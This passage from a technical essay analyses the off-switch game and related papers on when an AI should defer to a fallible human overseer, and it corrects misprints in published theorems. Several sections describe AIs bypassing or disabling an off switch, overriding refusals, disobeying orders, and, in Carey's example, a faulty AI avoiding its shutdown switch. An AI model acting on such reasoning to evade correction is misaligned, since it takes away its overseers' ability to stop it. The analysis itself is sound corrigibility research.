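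This happens because the Boltzmann rule fixes the ratio between the probabilities of any two options, regardless of what else is on the list. Alice is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely to stay at home as to book any particular room. Each added room therefore lowers the probability that she stays at home, even though a real person would probably first decide whether to go to that hotel at all.

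In the rational-or-random variant, extra rooms raise the probability of a booking only when Alice answers at random. With q = 0.8, she books the single room 10% of the time, because half of her random answers lead to it. With five rooms, five-sixths of her random answers lead to a booking, so the probability rises to 16.7%. It can never exceed 20%, however many rooms Rob lists.

If p stays fixed at 0.9, Alice stays at home 90% of the time regardless of the number of rooms. But a fixed p creates a different problem when two options are nearly equal in value. If one room is worth 30 to her and its neighbour 29.99, she should pick the first about half the time, since she can hardly tell them apart. With p = 0.9 she would pick it nine times out of ten, and taking the neighbouring room would count as a full mistake even though it is worth only 0.01 less to her.

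Normally distributed noise causes the same trouble as the Boltzmann rule if Alice misjudges each room independently, because every additional room is another chance for her to overestimate one. The trouble disappears if she misjudges the hotel as a whole, because her error is then the same for all five rooms and listing more of them makes no difference. To predict her choices from a longer menu, Rob would therefore have to know both how large her errors are and which of them are correlated.

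## When an AI should leave the decision to a p-rational overseer

The overseer in the off-switch game has only two options, so the problem with longer menus does not arise. If p is also the same for good and bad actions, the AI needs only p, the expected gain G and the expected loss L to decide whether to wait for her.

### The threshold

When the action is good, the overseer lets it through with probability p, which preserves pG of the expected gain. When it is bad, she lets it through by mistake with probability 1 − p, which costs (1 − p)L. Waiting is therefore worth

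pG − (1 − p)L,

while acting at once is still worth G − L and switching off is still worth 0.

Waiting beats acting when pG − (1 − p)L is greater than G − L. Adding L to both sides gives p(G + L) > G. In the same way, waiting beats switching off when p(G + L) > L. Waiting is therefore the best move exactly when

p > max(G, L) / (G + L),

where max(G, L) is the larger of the two numbers. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is Δ = p(G + L) − max(G, L). With p = 1 this is the smaller of G and L, as it was for the overseer who never errs.

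In the hotel example, G is 18 and L is 8, so the threshold is 18/26, or about 0.69. Rob should ask Alice even if she is wrong three times in ten. When Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so the threshold rises to 0.988. If Alice is wrong more often than about once in 80 decisions, Rob then serves her better by booking without asking.

An overseer who sometimes answers at random has p = (1 + q)/2, where q is the probability that she chooses deliberately. Putting this into the threshold gives q > |G − L| / (G + L). Since G − L is the expected utility of the action and G + L is the expected size of its utility, ignoring the sign, the condition is

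q > |E[U]| / E|U|.

For the first hotel this is 10/26, or about 0.38, so Rob should still ask Alice even if she answers at random 60% of the time.

The threshold for p is never below one half, because the larger of G and L is at least half their sum. It equals one half when G and L are equal. The AI then has no reason to prefer acting to doing nothing, so asking the overseer is worthwhile whenever p is above one half.

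At the other extreme, the threshold is 1 when either G or L is zero. The AI is then certain that the action is good or certain that it is not, so an overseer who makes any mistakes can only make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in Corollary 1 that if an AI knows the exact utility of its action, waiting is optimal if and only if the overseer is rational. (The formula in their proof swaps its two cases, which read literally would make waiting harmless with any overseer, but the corollary is correct.) With a fixed p, the AI doesn't even need to know the exact utility. If it is sure that the action is worth between 10 and 90, L is zero and it will bypass even an overseer who errs once in a million decisions.

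Benavoli and colleagues prove that uncertainty is also necessary when the overseer's errors come from normal noise. They conclude that an AI whose learning model ignores its own uncertainty risks disabling its off switch.

### What a refusal has to show

Consider an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. The expected gain G is 9 and the expected loss L is 5, so the threshold for p is 9/14, or about 0.643. Acting at once is worth G − L = 4.

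With p = 0.8, waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 5 = 6.2, so the AI should wait, even though the overseer is right only 80% of the time and an AI that always acted would be right 90% of the time. This is because the AI loses 50 whenever it is wrong to act, while most of the overseer's mistakes only forgo a gain of 10.

Most of her refusals are mistakes. She refuses a good action with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and a bad one with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so 18 of every 26 refusals block a good action. The AI should still accept them, because the expected utility of an action she has refused is (0.18 × 10 − 0.08 × 50) / 0.26, or about −8.5.

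With p = 0.6, waiting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 5 = 3.4, which is less than the 4 from acting. The probability that the action is good and the overseer refuses it is 0.36, and the probability that it is bad and she refuses it is 0.06. Even after a refusal, the action has an expected utility of about +1.4, so an AI that had promised to obey would be giving up an action it expected to benefit her.

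In general, waiting beats acting exactly when a refusal alone would convince the AI that the action was not worth taking, and waiting beats switching off exactly when an approval alone would convince it that the action was worth taking. Above the threshold, the AI would follow the overseer's answer even if it were free to ignore it. Neth's distinction between learning from the overseer and obeying her therefore makes no practical difference there, as long as the AI asks only once and has no other source of information.

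### Higher stakes and greater confidence

A larger possible harm does not always strengthen the case for asking the overseer. Suppose the good outcome stays at +10 with probability 0.9 and only the size of the bad outcome changes.

| Utility of the bad outcome | L | Threshold for p | Best move below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 | 0.900 | act |
| −50 | 5 | 0.643 | act |
| −90 | 9 | 0.500 | acting and switching off are equally good |
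| −200 | 20 | 0.690 | switch off |
| −1000 | 100 | 0.917 | switch off |

The threshold falls at first, because a worse outcome gives the AI more reason to check with the overseer. It reaches one half at −90 and then rises again. Beyond that point, the AI's best guess is that it should do nothing, so the overseer is useful only if her approval is strong enough evidence to make it act.

At a payoff of −1000, an overseer with p = 0.8 is no longer reliable enough for the AI to defer to her. Waiting for her would be worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 100 = −12.8, so the AI does better by switching itself off. With p = 0.95, waiting is worth 3.55 and the AI should ask. The game doesn't let the AI ask and then decline to act on an approval, so an AI that doubts the overseer's judgment on a dangerous action has to withdraw the action before she sees it.

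When p is low, what the AI does therefore depends on its best guess. If G is larger than L, the AI acts without permission, which in this game can mean disabling the off switch. If L is larger, it gives up the action. The threshold is the same in both cases because swapping G and L doesn't change the formula. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove a more general version of this symmetry. Reversing the sign of every utility in the AI's belief doesn't change the advantage of waiting, provided that the overseer is as likely to approve an action worth x as to refuse one worth −x.

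To see the effect of confidence alone, suppose the AI's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected gain is then

G = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where Φ is the same function as in the normal-noise rule, and φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x. L is G − μ. The table shows the threshold when μ is 1.

| Standard deviation of the AI's belief | AI's probability that the action is bad | Threshold for p |
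|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 0.623 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 0.779 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.929 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.996 |

An overseer who is right 90% of the time is worth asking if the standard deviation is 2, but not if it is 1. If it is 0.5, she would have to be right more than 99.5% of the time, and few people are that reliable at any task that needs judgment.

A developer might therefore want to make an AI less certain on purpose, so that it waits more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this idea by modelling a designer who builds an AI for unknown customers. The customers' utilities follow a normal distribution, and the AI receives a noisy estimate of each customer's utility before it decides. The AI produced the most value when the spread of its belief was exactly what the evidence justified. More uncertainty than that increased its incentive to wait but reduced its value to the customers,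 and the reduction was sharper when the AI had more actions to choose from.

Suppose the AI has the normal belief with mean 1, and the evidence justifies a standard deviation of 0.5, but the developer sets it to 2. The AI will now wait for an overseer with p = 0.8, because its threshold has dropped to 0.779. Under the justified belief, waiting for her is worth about 0.80 and acting is worth 1, so the customer loses a fifth of the expected value. Having an AI that people can stop may be worth that loss, but this can't be justified within the game, where only the overseer's utility counts.

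### Different success rates for good and bad actions

Theorem 9, the main result of Wängberg and colleagues, covers overseers whose success rate differs between good and bad actions. Let p⁺ be the probability that the overseer approves a good action and p⁻ the probability that she refuses a bad one. The other three of the theorem's five statistics describe the AI's belief. Together they determine G and L, so the value of waiting is

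p⁺G − (1 − p⁻)L.

Acting is better than waiting when (1 − p⁺)G, the gain that the overseer would block by mistake, is greater than p⁻L, the loss that she would prevent. Switching off is better than waiting when (1 − p⁻)L, the loss that she would let through, is greater than p⁺G, the gain that she would let through.

Waiting is best when the ratio G/L lies between (1 − p⁻)/p⁺ and p⁻/(1 − p⁺). Such a ratio exists only if p⁺ + p⁻ is greater than 1, meaning the overseer is more likely to approve a good action than a bad one. If p⁺ = p⁻ = p, then p must exceed one half.

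The condition is easy to meet. If a reviewer refuses 13.6% of bad commands, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and approves 98% of good ones, deferring to her is the best choice whenever G/L is between about 0.88 and 6.8. (The 98% is invented, since the experiment does not supply that figure.) For the action with G = 9 and L = 5, waiting for her is worth 0.98 × 9 − 0.864 × 5 = 4.5, which is 0.5 more than acting at once. She misses most of the dangerous commands, but the few she stops outweigh the very few useful ones she blocks.

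In the version with a possible loss of 1000, waiting for her would be worth about −78, so the AI should withdraw the action. Her approval provides almost no assurance, because she would probably approve a bad command too. An AI that relied on a single average success rate would greatly underestimate the expected loss. She answers correctly in 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 13.6%, or about 90%, of such cases, and putting p = 0.9 into the simple formula would give only −1.9 for waiting.

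### Misprints in Theorem 9 and Corollary 10

Theorem 9 in the June 2017 preprint has a different formula. In the notation used here, it gives the value of waiting as p⁺G − p⁻L. The proof below it correctly has 1 − p⁻ in place of p⁻. The overseer lets a bad action through when she errs, so L has to be multiplied by the probability of error, 1 − p⁻.

The printed formula is wrong for a perfect overseer. When both rates equal 1, it gives waiting a value of G − L, the same as acting at once, as if she approved every bad action. For the action with G = 9 and L = 5 and an overseer who is right 80% of the time, it gives 3.2 instead of 6.2. Acting at once is worth 4, so the formula would wrongly favour acting.

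Corollary 10, which compares acting with waiting, has a different mistake. According to the printed condition, the AI prefers to act if and only if

−p⁺G − p⁻L > 0.

This condition can never hold, because none of the four quantities is negative. An AI that followed it would never act without asking, however unreliable its overseer. The condition is missing the term G, which appears without explanation partway through the proof. The later steps lead to the correct condition, (1 − p⁺)G > p⁻L.

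The mistakes do not affect the paper's argument, but they matter to anyone who copies the formulas into a program. Wängberg and colleagues also published the paper in Springer's *Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence*, and readers who use the formulas from that version should check them against the proofs first.

### When mistakes depend on the stakes

Even with the misprints corrected, the theorem is less general than Wängberg and colleagues claim. They describe it as a complete account of the AI's choice for any belief and any kind of irrationality. But when the overseer's success rate varies with utility, the formula can give the wrong value for waiting, as it did with the hotels worth 10 and 50, and this can lead the AI to make the wrong move.

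Suppose an action is worth +100 with probability 0.25, +1 with probability 0.25 and −20 with probability 0.5. The overseer refuses the action half the time when it is worth +100 and otherwise never errs. She might be a manager who approves small improvements and rejects bad proposals, but is often too nervous to approve a major change that would help.

The AI calculates G as 25 + 0.25 = 25.25 and L as 10, so acting at once is worth 15.25. The overseer approves half of the +100 actions and all of the +1 actions. Since the two are equally likely, p⁺ is 0.75, and p⁻ is 1. Theorem 9 gives waiting a value of 0.75 × 25.25, or about 18.9, which favours waiting. The true value of waiting is 0.25 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.25 × 1 = 12.75, which is less than the 15.25 from acting at once.

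The error comes from merging all the good actions into one case and all the bad actions into another. The players' best moves depend only on the sign of U, but the value of waiting is an average across the four small games, so it also depends on the size of U. The proof multiplies the probability that the overseer approves a good action by the average utility of all good actions, which is 50.5 here. It should use the average utility of the good actions she approves, which is 34.

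There is a simple repair. Instead of counting the overseer's correct decisions, the AI can weight each possible case by its probability and by the size of its utility. Let A be the share of the total stakes, G + L, that she decides correctly. The value of waiting is then A(G + L) − L for any overseer whatever, and waiting is best exactly when

A > max(G, L) / (G + L).

This is the original threshold with A in place of p. The nervous manager is right 87.5% of the time, but she decides correctly on only 22.75 of the 35.25 units at stake, so A is 0.645. That is below the threshold of 0.716, so the AI should not wait for her.

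The drawback of this repair is that A depends on what the AI believes about its action and so changes from one proposal to the next, whereas a fixed p can describe the overseer in every situation. To calculate A, the AI would need to know how much was at stake in each of her past decisions, as well as whether she was right.

### Comparison with a noisily rational overseer

Someone who errs mainly when little is at stake has the opposite pattern to the nervous manager. Her A is higher than her plain success rate, so the AI should be willing to wait for her even if her error rate would be too high to justify waiting for a p-rational overseer.

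Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse her case in Theorem 2, which assumes that the AI's belief about U is normal. Let π(U) be the probability that the overseer approves an action worth U, and let π′ be the slope of that curve, meaning how quickly approval becomes more likely as utility rises. Let C be the event that she overrules the AI's best guess, either by stopping an action with a positive expected utility or by allowing one with a negative expected utility. The advantage of waiting is

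Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

The second term is what the AI would expect to lose if the overseer overruled it at random. The first term is the variance of the AI's belief about the action's utility, multiplied by how strongly the overseer's decisions respond to that utility. If approval does not become more likely on average as utility rises, the first term is zero or negative and the AI gains nothing by waiting.

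The theorem does not depend on the Boltzmann rule, and it also gives the right answer for a p-rational overseer. Suppose p = 0.9 and the AI's belief about U has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The probability of approval jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 where U crosses zero. The average slope is the height of this jump, 0.8, multiplied by the density of the AI's belief at zero, 0.176. Multiplying the slope by the variance, 4, gives a first term of 0.563. The overseer refuses 34.7% of the time, so the second term is 0.347, and the advantage of waiting is 0.563 − 0.347 = 0.216. The formula p(G + L) − max(G, L) gives the same result.

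For a Boltzmann overseer, Agrawal and colleagues reduce the condition to a single comparison. Waiting is at least as good as either alternative if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the AI should wait for any overseer whose noise β is at most 2. If the standard deviation is 0.5, β must be at most 0.125.

Agrawal and colleagues prove this by calculus, but a short argument shows why the condition is so simple. Suppose μ is positive and the AI learned that the size of U is d, but not its sign. Under the AI's normally distributed belief, the odds that the action is good would be exp(2μd/σ²) to 1. The odds that a Boltzmann overseer decides correctly at stakes of d are exp(d/β) to 1. Since the possible gain and loss are both d, the AI should follow either its own belief or the overseer, whichever is more likely to be right. The overseer is more likely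 to be right if 1/β is greater than 2μ/σ², and this condition doesn't depend on d because both exponents are proportional to d.

At the limit, a Boltzmann overseer is therefore as reliable as the AI's own best guess, whatever the stakes. If the AI's belief has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, its guess is right 69.1% of the time, so a Boltzmann overseer needs to be right in only 69.1% of cases, while a p-rational overseer needs to be right in 77.9%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the figures are 97.7% and 99.6%. The p-rational overseer has to be right more often because her error rate does not fall as the stakes rise. An AI that assumed the wrong kind of overseer could bypass someone it should have asked.

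The main effect is the same in both models. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated Δ for many combinations of σ and β and found that a confident AI with a very noisy overseer would stop deferring. It would act if μ was positive and switch itself off if μ was negative. If μ was zero, waiting was optimal at every level of noise, which corresponds to the threshold of one half for a p-rational overseer.

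Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a toddler in a driverless car pairs a confident AI with a noisy overseer. Suppose that reaching preschool is worth 1 more than stopping, but a fault with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring would make driving on worth −1000. G is then almost 1 and L is 0.1, so the threshold for p is about 0.91. A toddler who presses the button more or less at random is far below it, so the car should keep driving. An attentive adult who could recognise the fault might well exceed it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the argument depends on the child's limited reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

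If a warning light raised the chance of a fault to 1 in 100, L would be 10 and the threshold would again be about 0.91, so the car should pull over without consulting the child. At an intermediate chance of about 1 in 1000, G and L are nearly equal and the threshold drops to one half. Under the model, the car should then ask the toddler if the child is right even slightly more than half the time. This sounds ridiculous only because it is hard to imagine a car so unsure whether to stop. The case for ignoring the child depends as much on the car's confidence in its own driving as on the child's age.

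## What the case for deference assumes

A car that ignores a toddler is safe only if it has the right goal and a sound estimate of the chance of a fault. The off-switch game grants its AI both of these and a good deal more. Written out in full, the argument that an AI will leave its off switch working has six premises:

1. The AI wants what the overseer wants.
2. It is unsure what that is, so its action could turn out to be good or bad for her.
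3. The overseer knows whether the action is good.
4. She is right often enough, which for a p-rational overseer means that p is above the threshold.
5. The AI's estimate of p is correct.
6. Her answer binds the AI.

If all six premises hold, the AI maximises expected utility by waiting for the overseer's decision. The threshold formula shows what happens if the AI is too confident or the overseer errs too often. The other premises are easy to overlook because they are built into the rules of the game.

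An AI could also wait for reasons other than uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses between acting and asking, and a human chooses whether to oversee it. The off-switch game is the special case in which the human always oversees the AI. The AI asks because of the rewards it has learned to expect, so it might ask even when it is sure what the human wants. Its deference then depends on whoever designed the rewards.

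### Asking and handing over control

An AI can ask a question without promising to act on the answer. If it is free to override the overseer, it obeys "stop" only when the expected loss that she rightly prevents is greater than the expected gain that she blocks by mistake:

pL > (1 − p)G.

If the action is worth either +10 or −50, as before, and the overseer has p = 0.6, this AI still expects +1.43 from acting after being told to stop, so it acts.

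If an AI would go ahead whether or not its overseer approved, her answer makes no difference. The AI loses nothing by asking, so it could ask every time, however unreliable she was. An AI bound by the answer would not ask an overseer with p = 0.6 at all, so it might look less cooperative. How often an AI asks for permission is therefore poor evidence that people can stop it, and its behaviour after a refusal is much better evidence.

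Above the threshold, both AIs obey a refusal, but later evidence can lead them to act differently. With p = 0.8, the odds that the action is good are 18 to 8 after a refusal. Suppose the action then passes an automatic test that is right 90% of the time, independently of the overseer's mistakes. The odds become 162 to 8, and the expected utility of going ahead rises from −8.5 to +7.2. The AI that is free to override her now does so, while the other stays off.

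If the AI has the right goal and the test is as good as it thinks, overriding the overseer serves her better. A binding promise is worth having in case one of these assumptions is false. Both assumptions hold in the game, so the game cannot show why an AI should keep its promise when it calculates that breaking it would be better.

### Orders that the AI may disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that is free to disobey orders. At each step, a human orders the robot to take an action, and the robot decides what to do. Both want to maximize the human's reward, but only she knows how the reward depends on the action. In the version used in most of the paper, the steps are unconnected. Each action has a list of features, as a drink has a temperature and a strength, and its reward is a weighted sum of those features. The robot has to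 infer the weights from her orders.

Milli and colleagues define a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order. The robot's autonomy advantage is the extra reward it expects compared with a robot that follows every order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so any gain requires some disobedience.

A robot can serve a p-rational human better by learning her preferences than by obeying every order. Suppose Alice has a fixed preference for either coffee or tea, and each morning she orders the drink she prefers with probability 0.8. Rob, a robot, starts with no idea which she prefers. Each order for coffee multiplies the odds that she prefers coffee by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so after three coffee orders the odds are 64 to 1. If she orders tea on the fourth morning, the odds fall to 16 to 1, and Rob should bring coffee anyway. In the long run, Rob will follow only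 the 80% of her orders that are right and bring the drink she prefers every morning, whereas an obedient robot would bring it on 80% of mornings.

If Alice is right only 60% of the time, Rob can eventually correct more mistakes, but each order multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so Rob needs longer to learn.

Milli and colleagues prove similar results for their own model, in which the human follows the Boltzmann rule. The best possible robot acts on the average of its belief about the weights, and it does at least as well in expectation as an obedient robot. The best robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Any robot whose estimate converges on the true weights ends up following only the orders that are best for the human.

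They also simulated the process with ten actions, ten features and a noise level β of 2, drawing the weights and features from normal distributions. As the robot learned, its advantage grew and its obedience fell. With noisier humans, the advantage grew more slowly but reached a higher level.

The simulated robot estimated the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that made the orders so far most probable, without using a prior. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot is at least as obedient to the first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights. The maximum-likelihood robot follows that order whenever some possible weights would make the ordered action best. The proof requires a limit on the size of the weights, since a single order would otherwise make the estimate infinite. A robot with a prior may reject even the first order.

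### When the AI misjudges the overseer

In one round of the off-switch game, a wrong estimate of p does harm only if it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The expected loss is then the distance between the true p and the threshold, multiplied by G + L. With G = 9 and L = 5, an AI that thinks p is 0.6 when it is really 0.8 acts alone and loses 2.2 on average. If it thinks p is 0.8 when it is really 0.6, it waits for the overseer and loses 0.6 on average.

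Overestimating people's rationality is not always the safer mistake. If the bad outcome is −1000 instead of −50, an AI that mistakes an overseer with p = 0.8 for one with p = 0.95 will show her an action it should have withdrawn, for an expected loss of 12.8.

Over many rounds, the damage depends on how the AI learns. Milli and colleagues show that their maximum-likelihood robot takes the same actions whatever noise level β it assumes. The probability of an order depends only on the weights divided by β, so a robot that assumes twice the noise estimates weights twice as large and still ranks the actions in the same order. A wrong β can change the actions of the robot that would be best under a correct model, because β determines how far the orders move that robot from its prior beliefs.

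An error in Rob's estimate of p can be harmless too. If Rob uses maximum likelihood with any p above one half, its best guess at the drink Alice prefers is the one she has ordered more often. With p below one half, Rob would guess the other drink, so it still has to know that Alice does better than chance.

Leaving a feature of the human's preferences out of the robot's model is a more serious error. In the simulations, a robot with this flaw obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features obeyed more and still eventually gained as much as it could from its autonomy. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards too many features.

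Suppose Alice prefers tea when she has a cold, but Rob's model of her preferences doesn't include colds as a feature. After she orders coffee three times, Rob will treat an order for tea as a mistake. He will therefore bring her coffee even when she has a cold and good reason to ask for tea.

Milli and colleagues suggest a check for this. The robot obeys for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) and compares each order with the action it would have chosen if it had learned only from that order. A maximum-likelihood robot with a good model should nearly always agree. If it often disagrees, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, the check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were. They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of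 obedience until their models are better.

### An AI with the wrong goal

The robot in that model may misunderstand the human, but its goal is to serve her. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers an AI that has the wrong goal because a programmer made a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an AI learns a human's goal while working with her. Carey's AI models the human as rational-or-random, with a less than 1% chance that she picks at random, so her unreliability does not cause the trouble.

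In the simplest example, the AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which and gives an order. In nine cases out of ten the AI's program is correct, and the AI learns what it needs from her order. In the other one, a sign error turns the −50 into +54, and the faulty AI prefers the risky action whatever she says because it expects at least 2 from it. This loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5, leaving it at about −1 even if everything else goes as well as possible.

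An off switch does not help if the AI can ignore it, because the faulty AI expects a utility of 0 from shutting down and at least 2 from carrying on. Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-code the AI to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action and switch the AI off if it starts the risky one instead. This strategy is worth 1 when the AI works properly and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average.

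That protection disappears if the AI can avoid the places where the human can stop it. In Carey's next example, the faulty AI takes a detour around the switch. It correctly models the human's behaviour as slightly random, so it can reliably avoid a shutdown only by staying away from the switch. Even a human error rate below 1% can therefore give an AI a reason to stay out of its overseer's reach.

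Carey tries two remedies. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes the AI shut itself down even when it works properly, so the human gains nothing from having it. The second is Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference, which in its simplest form gives the AI the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. Whether this works depends on trivial details. If disabling the switch would slightly reduce the AI's reward, the AI leaves it alone. If disabling it brings a small benefit, perhaps because the AI can use the switch's hardware for something else, the AI does so and the human loses control again.

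A defender of the original argument can reply that the faulty AI is not uncertain enough, because it never considers that its goal might have the wrong sign. Suppose it gave this a probability of 1% and then heard "stop" from a human who is wrong one time in 200. If its goal is correct, the risky action is worth 28 on average and her "stop" is a rare mistake. The expected gain from ignoring her is then 0.99 × 0.005 × 28, or about 0.14. If the goal has the wrong sign, "stop" is what she would normally say in the half of cases where the action is worth −50. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.995 × 50, or about 0.25. The loss is larger than the gain, so the AI should obey, and even a small doubt about the sign of its goal would restore the case for deference.

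Carey anticipates this reply and argues that the AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, but reasoning about all possible worlds and goals is computationally intractable. Designers will use approximations, any of which may contain a bug. For example, suppose a bug makes the AI's software record a good action and a bad one as the same action. The AI will predict every order correctly, pass the check proposed by Milli and colleagues, and then carry out the bad action indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the AI will permanently ignore shutdown commands.

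The disagreement is partly about which part of the program people can trust. The original argument depends on the AI having sound beliefs about its goal. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can check rigorously and that overrides the rest of the program, in an AI with no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a system could probably be described within the same framework, but does not give that description.

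### An overseer who knows less than the AI

Even an AI with the right goal and a perfectly rational overseer may have reason to bypass her. Garber and colleagues show this with a game in which each player sees something that the other does not. A user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has written is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

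| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a user with version 1.0 faces an equal chance of +3 and −5, which averages −1, so she refuses. A user with version 2.0 faces an equal chance of −1 and +5, which averages 2, so she approves. The expected payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The AI does better if it runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best the AI and the human can achieve without talking to each other.

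The user makes no errors of reasoning, but her p is 0 for legacy code and 1 for modern code. She refuses legacy code on version 1.0, where it would work, and approves it on version 2.0, where it would fail. Averaging the two values would give 0.5, as if she chose at random. The AI knows which type of code it has written, so it knows in advance whether her answer will be right.

If the AI told her the type of code, she would decide correctly in all four cases and the expected payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, there is an optimal arrangement in which it always defers. This is a strong argument for making AIs explain their proposals, provided the overseer can absorb the explanation. A developer with seconds to judge a long command may not be able to.

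Partly closing the information gap between the user and the AI can make the AI ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the user at first sees only whether hers begins with 1 or 2, and the best policy is for the AI to ask about both types of code. If she sees the full version number, the best expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the AI must ask about only one type to achieve it, since always asking would yield 7/6. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which the AI asks less often because it has less information, or because it can send the user more messages but still can't tell her everything it knows.

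These results depend partly on what the user can infer from being asked a question. If the AI asks only about modern code, being asked is enough to identify the type. However, the same examples work for a user who never draws such inferences.

These policies maximise the user's payoff, but Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs in a model may not capture everything people care about, in which case an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise them could do harm. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

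### An AI that first learns from the overseer's choices

Benavoli and colleagues treat the off-switch problem as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message, and the other acts on it. The overseer's message is the record of her earlier choices between risotto recipes. The AI learns what she wants from this record, then decides whether to adopt a new recipe, keep the old one or let her choose.

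How uncertain the AI is depends on how its software processes the choices it observes. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the AI received 30 noisy choices and processed them by one of four methods. An AI that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred. The other three methods kept a range of possible utility functions and led to similar decisions. These decisions were much better than the first method's, even when the AI's uncertainty was represented only roughly.

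They also drop the assumption that questions don't burden the overseer. If a question lowers the overseer's utility by c, waiting for a p-rational overseer is best only when p(G + L) − max(G, L) is greater than c. When Rob was 90% sure that Alice wanted the hotel, this advantage was half a point even if she never erred, so a question that annoyed her more than that would not be worth asking. An AI with no uncertainty would bypass even a perfect overseer if asking imposed any burden. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise an AI for sending them messages. But if the interruptions do burden people, an AI that ignores this will ask too often.

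A choice can also be perfectly rational and still fail to correct an AI that misunderstands its purpose. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a human and a robot build a shape from blocks. Each has one block left to place, and the human goes first. The shape she wants needs both blocks at the side, while an alternative needs one at the side and one on top. The robot gives her shape a probability of only 20%.

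She puts her block at the side, the only correct move. The robot expects someone who wanted her shape to do this every time, and someone who wanted the alternative to do it half the time. Her move doubles the odds that she wants her shape from 1:4 to 2:4. The robot's belief in her shape rises only to one third, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. She cannot prevent this if the robot's initial belief is below one third, even though the robot assumes that she never makes a mistake.

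The error is to treat the human as if she were working alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes she chooses her move partly to inform it. If she wanted the alternative shape, she could have made that clear with no downside by putting her block on top, so the robot concludes from a block at the side that she wants the other shape. They prove that this reasoning identifies the goal at once if the human is perfectly rational and such signals have no downside. Other researchers have worried that such robots are more sensitive to wrong assumptions about people. A human who wanted the alternative shape but put her block at the side without thinking about signals would now get the wrong one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least responds to what people do, which gives them more control over the outcome.

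### Several AIs with one overseer

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the p-rational model to two AIs. Each AI can choose between two ordinary moves or ask a human to choose for it. The AIs believe that the human picks the better move with probability p, and they are unsure which of two games they are playing. The paper calls the system corrigible if its only Nash equilibrium is for both AIs to ask.

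When each AI has a best move that does not depend on what the other does, greater human rationality makes both more willing to ask the human. But if one of the possible games resembles rock-paper-scissors, where each player's best move depends on the other's, then for some beliefs an AI asks more often as the human becomes less rational. The rule that an AI should defer more to more rational overseers can therefore fail when another AI is reacting to its choices.

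The simple rule also holds when one AI defends a computer network against an attacker. The human has seen the attacker's move, and the defender must follow her advice if it asks for it. The defender should ask for advice when the losses she is expected to prevent outweigh the gains she is expected to spoil, compared with each of the two moves it could make without her. This is the same comparison between pL and (1 − p)G, averaged over the attacker's possible moves. The defender never gains by asking a human whose advice is a coin toss, and it always has an incentive to ask one who never errs if it is unsure which of its moves is better.

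Dable-Heath and colleagues also convert the original off-switch game into their format, but they mistakenly reduce the AI's belief to the probability that the action is good, because they claim that only the order of the outcomes affects the equilibrium. The sizes of the outcomes affect it too. For the action worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, treating the gain and loss as equally large would raise the threshold from 0.643 to 0.9. An AI that used the conversion would then bypass an overseer with p = 0.8 when it should wait for her.

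### Language models and mistaken overseers

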